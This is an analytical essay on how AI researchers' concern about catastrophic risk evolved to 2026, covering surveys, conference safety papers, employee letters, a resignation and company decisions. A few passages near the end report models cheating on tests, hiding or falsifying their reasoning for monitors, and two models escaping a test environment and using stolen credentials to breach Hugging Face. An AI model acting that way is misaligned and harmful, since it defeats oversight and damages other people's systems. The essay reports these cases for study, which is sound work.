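Bengio's account is more revealing because he had already heard the argument. He writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he read Russell's 2019 book on the dangers of advanced AI before it came out. He understood the argument intellectually, but he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and carried on with his work. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its mistakes, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 then seemed noticeably better at reasoning, though he suspected its design was much the same. He came to think, with 90% confidence, that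 human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He then signed the pause letter, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

These are only two people, and people aren't always right about why they changed their minds. A scientist might also prefer to credit new evidence rather than a colleague. But neither man mentions a course, workshop or prize, and both describe reacting to what AI systems could do.

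But the models alone weren't enough to change researchers' minds. LeCun saw the same systems and still thought AI would have no drive for self-preservation unless people built one in. Nick Frosst, who worked for Hinton at Google and now builds language models at Cohere, the AI company he co-founded, says they have no potential to "go rogue". To become worried, a researcher seems to need both a reason to think that powerful AI is close and a reason to think it would be dangerous. Years earlier, Russell's book had given Bengio some of the reason to think it would be dangerous, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave him a reason to think it was close.

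The models therefore probably caused most of the change in what researchers expected and triggered the change in what the most famous ones said in public. Safety arguments influenced what those researchers concluded from the models, but the arguments Bengio credits predate the efforts of 2022.

### The case for an indirect effect

The efforts of 2022 may have done more to help worried researchers start safety work than to make them worried. A professor who decided to work on safety after reading the extinction statement in May 2023 would have needed problems to study, money, and students who knew the subject. Some of these existed because people had started preparing before ChatGPT. The National Science Foundation's safety grants, for instance, followed a year of negotiation.

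The extinction statement is the best example. Hendrycks had spent the previous two years working out how to talk to machine learning researchers about existential risk, and the Center for AI Safety described field-building as part of its mission. Its statement asked for no particular policy and won the support of company leaders, which the pause letter had mostly failed to win. Organisers of later appeals have used a similar approach. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi thinks the July 2026 letter by employees of frontier companies attracted more support because the employees avoided the word "pause" and didn't spell out the full extent of the danger.

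The 2022 AI Impacts survey became useful in the same way. It came out four months before ChatGPT, so when journalists wanted to know whether AI researchers were worried, they already had a figure to quote. By late May 2023, AI Impacts had listed nine articles and interviews from that year that cited the survey, five of them in the New York Times. Some people misreported the results, but without the survey journalists would have had to rely on anecdotes.

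Researchers have also built on the early work. Field transcribed 42 of Gates's interviews, used an AI model to extract the main objections to AI safety, and turned the top nine into statements for the 2025 survey.

The programmes also supplied staff. BlueDot Impact believes that most of 20 people from its 2022 course would not otherwise be working on AI safety. Struckman and Kupiec cite an estimate from early 2023 that only 80 to 120 people worked on alignment full time. That estimate must use a narrower definition than BlueDot's, because a year later BlueDot counted more people than that from this one course. Even so, 20 extra people would be a noticeable addition to a safety field of a few hundred, though negligible compared with attendance at NeurIPS.

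The main objection to crediting the 2022 efforts is that others might have done the same work slightly later. The Future of Life Institute had already shown that it could collect thousands of signatures, and AI safety would have attracted money and students after ChatGPT anyway. If so, the early efforts only sped up the change by perhaps a year or two. That is much less than causing it, but it could still be valuable when AI is improving quickly.

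### What data would confirm it?

If the indirect effect is real, early preparation should have made the most difference after ChatGPT came out. Researchers could test this by comparing universities that had a safety group before November 2022 with similar ones that didn't. Suppose the universities with a group went from two safety papers a year to eight, and those without one went from one to three. The first increase is four papers larger, and having a group might explain that difference. Safety groups probably started where interest was already growing, so the comparison would also need several years of data from before 2022.

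Old application records could show whether the programmes changed participants' careers. ML Safety Scholars turned down roughly 350 people, some of whom must have been nearly as strong as the weakest students it admitted. The jobs and publications of these rejected applicants since then would suggest what the weakest admitted students would have done without the programme.

Questioning the same researchers repeatedly would help show what changed their minds. AI Impacts started doing this in 2022, when it contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys. It could return to the people who answered in 2022 and ask what they had read, whom they had talked to, and when their views changed. They might misremember, but comparing their new answers with those from 2022 would show whether their views had changed.

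Measuring norms would require a separate question about what researchers think their colleagues believe. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform humans at everything, and only 10% said "a lot". Nobody seems to have asked the same question about the risk of extinction, either before or after the statement. The Center for AI Safety could also help by publishing how many researchers it invited to sign, how many refused and why.

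## Has concern changed what researchers do?

A researcher who is worried about AI may sacrifice nothing by choosing a safety topic for her next paper. She could lose a promotion if she criticises her employer in public, and she gives up her job if she resigns. Actions that require a greater sacrifice are better evidence that she means what she says in surveys, but they don't necessarily make AI safer.

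### Safety's share of research papers

The most useful count of machine learning researchers' work comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted between 2019 and summer 2026. An AI model classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class covers misalignment and other risks from the most advanced systems, so a paper on biased hiring software wouldn't count.

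| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Safety's share of papers grew more than eightfold between 2022 and 2026, to about one twelfth. Hendrycks wanted one third, though he was talking about people, not papers. The sharpest rise came in 2024. Authors probably started most of that year's papers in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and around the time of the open statements.

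Some of the growth may come from the way the papers were sorted. Adversarial robustness was already a popular topic in 2021, as Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues noted, yet this count includes only 31 safety papers from that year, so the AI model must have put most robustness papers in other classes. If a researcher switches from studying attacks on image classifiers to studying attacks on chatbots, her work may move into the safety class without her becoming more concerned about safety. The model also sorted papers only by how authors described their work, and authors have more reason to mention safety now that reviewers respect it.

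Even so, relabelling is unlikely to explain a rise from 48 papers to 999. The growth came mostly from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a detectable link to a safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available. The search missed about a tenth of such links, but correcting for that would still leave over 80% of the 2026 papers without one. BlueDot, which has an interest in the field's growth, helped pay for the analysis, but anyone can check the data and the instructions given to the AI model.

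Ordinary researchers have taken up safety problems in large numbers, which is close to what Woodside and Hendrycks hoped for, but these aren't necessarily the problems that matter most for preventing extinction. Across all years, 28% of the safety papers are about interpretability (how models work internally) and 20% are about alignment training. Alignment training probably includes methods like learning from people's ratings, which also made chatbots more useful. Only 34 of the 2,328 papers are about scheming and deception, and nine are about control (preventing an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to). Much work on these subjects appears on forums and in company reports, which the analysis didn't cover.

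### Safety in the rest of AI research

The evidence is less encouraging beyond the top conferences. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, tracks English-language research on all kinds of AI, including its uses in medicine and other sciences. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, researchers published about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives a total of about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. The number of safety articles published each year more than quadrupled over that period, with an especially big jump in 2023, but their share was still about 2% because the rest of AI research was growing too.

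The newest data cover 2019 to 2024. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with an American author, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles in all. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine made up roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. Safety's share would then be just under 3%. This estimate is too rough to show a real increase from 2%, particularly since ETO had also revised its underlying data.

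ETO's definition of safety is much broader than the one used for the conference figures, and includes fairness, gender bias and explainable models. Its share is still lower because it measures safety research as a share of a far larger body of work. ETO's total includes, for example, work by hospital teams that train models to read X-rays, who rarely submit to NeurIPS. The conference figures are therefore a better guide to whether machine learning's own culture changed.

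### The number of safety researchers

The number of safety specialists has grown more slowly than the number of safety papers. Organisations that focus on AI safety had roughly 300 technical staff in 2022 and 600 in 2025, while their staff in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work grew from about 100 to 500. These are rough estimates of full-time positions. They exclude some Chinese groups and many academics who study safety at organisations that don't use the word, and they include a few people at safety organisations who do other work.

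Over the same three years, the number of papers accepted at the three conferences grew about 2.5 times, while the number of technical specialists only doubled. Yet the number of safety papers grew more than 15 times, most likely because many people who wouldn't call themselves safety researchers now write the occasional safety paper.

Most researchers who took up safety work probably didn't sacrifice anything by doing so. In 2022, a student who worried about fraudulent emails would have risked her career by spending a year on misuse. Now she could publish a method for stopping a chatbot from writing such emails, and would find plenty of earlier work to compare it with. The growth in safety papers is therefore good evidence that incentives changed, but much weaker evidence of how far researchers would go if safety conflicted with their careers.

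### Asking for the right to warn

Speaking out can be riskier, especially for people at frontier companies. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies knew far more about the dangers of their systems than they were required to disclose, and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from raising concerns with anyone but the companies themselves. They added that ordinary whistleblower protections didn't help much, because these focus on illegal activity and no law yet covered many of the risks.

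The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that staff had already earned.
- They would set up an anonymous way for staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let staff raise concerns in public, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
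- They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information public after other routes had failed.

Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee who gave a name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. INSAG had asked whether nuclear researchers had a way to get bad news to the people accountable for safety. The signatories said they had no such channel they could trust, and most of those who still had jobs to lose were unwilling to give their names.

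### Pacing the Frontier

Two years later, far more people signed openly. An early version of *Pacing the Frontier*, the appeal by employees of frontier companies, had 1,171 of the eventual 1,386 signatures. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. They warned of a real risk that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI progress.

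Signing did not commit them to anything else, such as slowing their own work or turning down a project, and no company took on an obligation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that "they don't want a pause". He said they wanted the option of one later, with a third party to support it.

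John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave a better reason for signing such a mild statement. He said it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. In the earlier example of ten worried students who all keep quiet, each would learn from a list of names that the others were worried too. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

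Frontier companies may have become much safer places to speak between 2024 and 2026, but the two letters don't establish this because they made different demands. The first accused employers of silencing their staff. The second asked a government for help, and the most senior people at several employers signed it. An engineer at Anthropic took little risk by signing the second letter, since her own chief executive had publicly taken the same position.

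A post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is stronger evidence that norms had changed. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Few people in other dangerous industries could say this about their employer's main product and expect to keep their jobs.

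### A resignation

Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just announced he was leaving. Coxon had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years. On 8 September he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that they were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Coxon thought Anthropic was racing to build it first because it believed it was the only responsible company, according to *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026).

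Coxon also gave up money. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested, or become his to keep. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and the timing supports him, because a person who wanted to profit from Anthropic's reputation would have stayed until the options vested in November.

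Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached over 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day Coxon resigned that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

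Effects inside the companies are harder to find. Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, and there is no clear public sign that either changed a decision because Coxon left. Resigning can put pressure on an employer that struggles to replace people, as Kroll and colleagues argue, but it also removes a worried person from the company. Suppose five members of a team of 20 would object to a rushed release, and all five resign. Their replacements will probably be people who knew about the resignations and wanted the job anyway, so the next rushed release may meet no objections.

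Hubinger and Coxon apparently agreed about the danger, but one stayed and the other left. Someone who stays can still work on the problem and argue with colleagues, while someone who leaves can speak more freely and stops contributing to the race. Their choices don't show which of them cares more about safety.

Quieter refusals are mostly invisible, because researchers who turn down a job at a frontier company or ask to move to another project usually do so privately. The 2019 survey asked researchers whether they would resign over autonomous weapons, but there are no comparable figures on how many have refused work because they feared humans would lose control of AI.

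### Employees who doubt their own models

By November 2026 the doubts extended to unreleased models. The reporter Madison Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). They said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought this was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

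They explained that companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and that more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers used to catch this cheating by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. But the sources said that the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

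Several employees said executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become, and researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

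Mills's report can't show how common these doubts are, because its sources were not a random sample and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones. "Many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff. The report is better evidence of what people inside the companies were debating, since both companies replied without denying that the debates had taken place.

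One proposal in those debates was to keep the strongest models inside the companies. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but not from a model that escapes while its developers are testing it. Two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased research model, had already escaped this way in the summer of 2026. They broke out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they took the answers to a test they were being given. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

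### "Not a safe AI company"

The harshest criticism of Anthropic's conduct came from people who had spent years trying to make AI researchers care about safety. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

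*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the Center for AI Safety's three charges against Anthropic. The Center said that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and in February weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on the safeguards its models need. The weaker version dropped Anthropic's commitments to pause even if its rivals did not pause.

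The last charge is the most informative about safety culture, because anyone can compare the two versions of the policy. Anthropic's comments to Mills six days later bear on this charge, though they were not a reply to the statement. The company still says it may hold back even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. It has kept the option of pausing but dropped its promise to pause. Its defenders could argue that pausing alone achieves little while competitors carry on. But a promise matters most when a company would prefer not to keep it, and Anthropic now has shareholders who may also prefer that it didn't pause. Critics told McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, that going public would test its commitment to safety.

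The signatures are weak evidence about researchers. The signatories listed on the site include mathematicians, novelists and lawyers, and none lists a current job at a frontier company. They also disagree about the risks. Thomas Dietterich, who had turned down the 2023 survey as too focused on doom, signed alongside Nate Soares, who thinks AI could well cause human extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible.

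The statement could also discourage companies from making safety promises. The signatories singled out Anthropic because it, unlike its rivals, presents itself as a safety company. A company that never promised to pause can't be accused of breaking that promise, so its managers might decide it is safer not to make one. NeurIPS faced a similar problem when it asked authors to admit to possible harms. But a company has little reason to keep a safety commitment if it can drop it without anyone complaining.

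Hendrycks signed the statement as the center's director. In 2022 he had hoped to improve the field's culture by giving researchers interesting problems and prestige. Anthropic has many researchers who work on those problems and talk openly about extinction, but he still thinks the company is reckless. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a wider split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

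### When has concern changed a decision?

The best evidence of a working safety culture would be a company giving something up because someone raised a concern. There are a few possible examples from 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development and shut down the research model involved. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, and Anthropic delayed the pretraining of one model.

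These decisions presumably slowed the companies down, so safety had some influence. But most followed accidents, and even a company that ignores its staff may react to an accident that makes the news. In OpenAI's case, Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Anthropic's delay is more promising because it seems to have been a precaution, though the company didn't tell Mills how long it lasted or who had asked for it.

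Other decisions suggest that concern has not changed behavior. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. If he is right, the company resisted a check on its conduct while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Anthropic abandoned a pledge that resembled the agreements engineers and managers make in advance about when new features must wait. Such agreements are useful because they give cautious staff some authority before an argument starts.

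Most of the employees who spoke to Mills seem to have had concerns but no authority to stop things, much like the engineers at the company that made Challenger's boosters. Frontier companies may well be more open than that company was, since their staff can disagree with them in front of millions of people, but being free to object doesn't give staff that authority.

Executives such as Amodei and Pachocki have much more authority, but they say competition keeps them from acting alone. Competition reasonably explains why they don't pause, but it explains less well the decisions that depend less on rivals, such as how closely to monitor internal models, whether to support outside audits, and whether to spend more on safety than the roughly 6% of research computing power that Anthropic spent in a sample week in July.

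Public evidence suggests that the frontier companies have some of the attitudes and norms of a good safety culture, but it's doubtful that they have the practices. They could settle much of this by publishing how often staff formally objected to a training run or release in the past year, how often those objections led to a delay, and who overruled the rest. The anonymous reporting process that 13 employees asked for in 2024 would have been one way to start collecting those figures.
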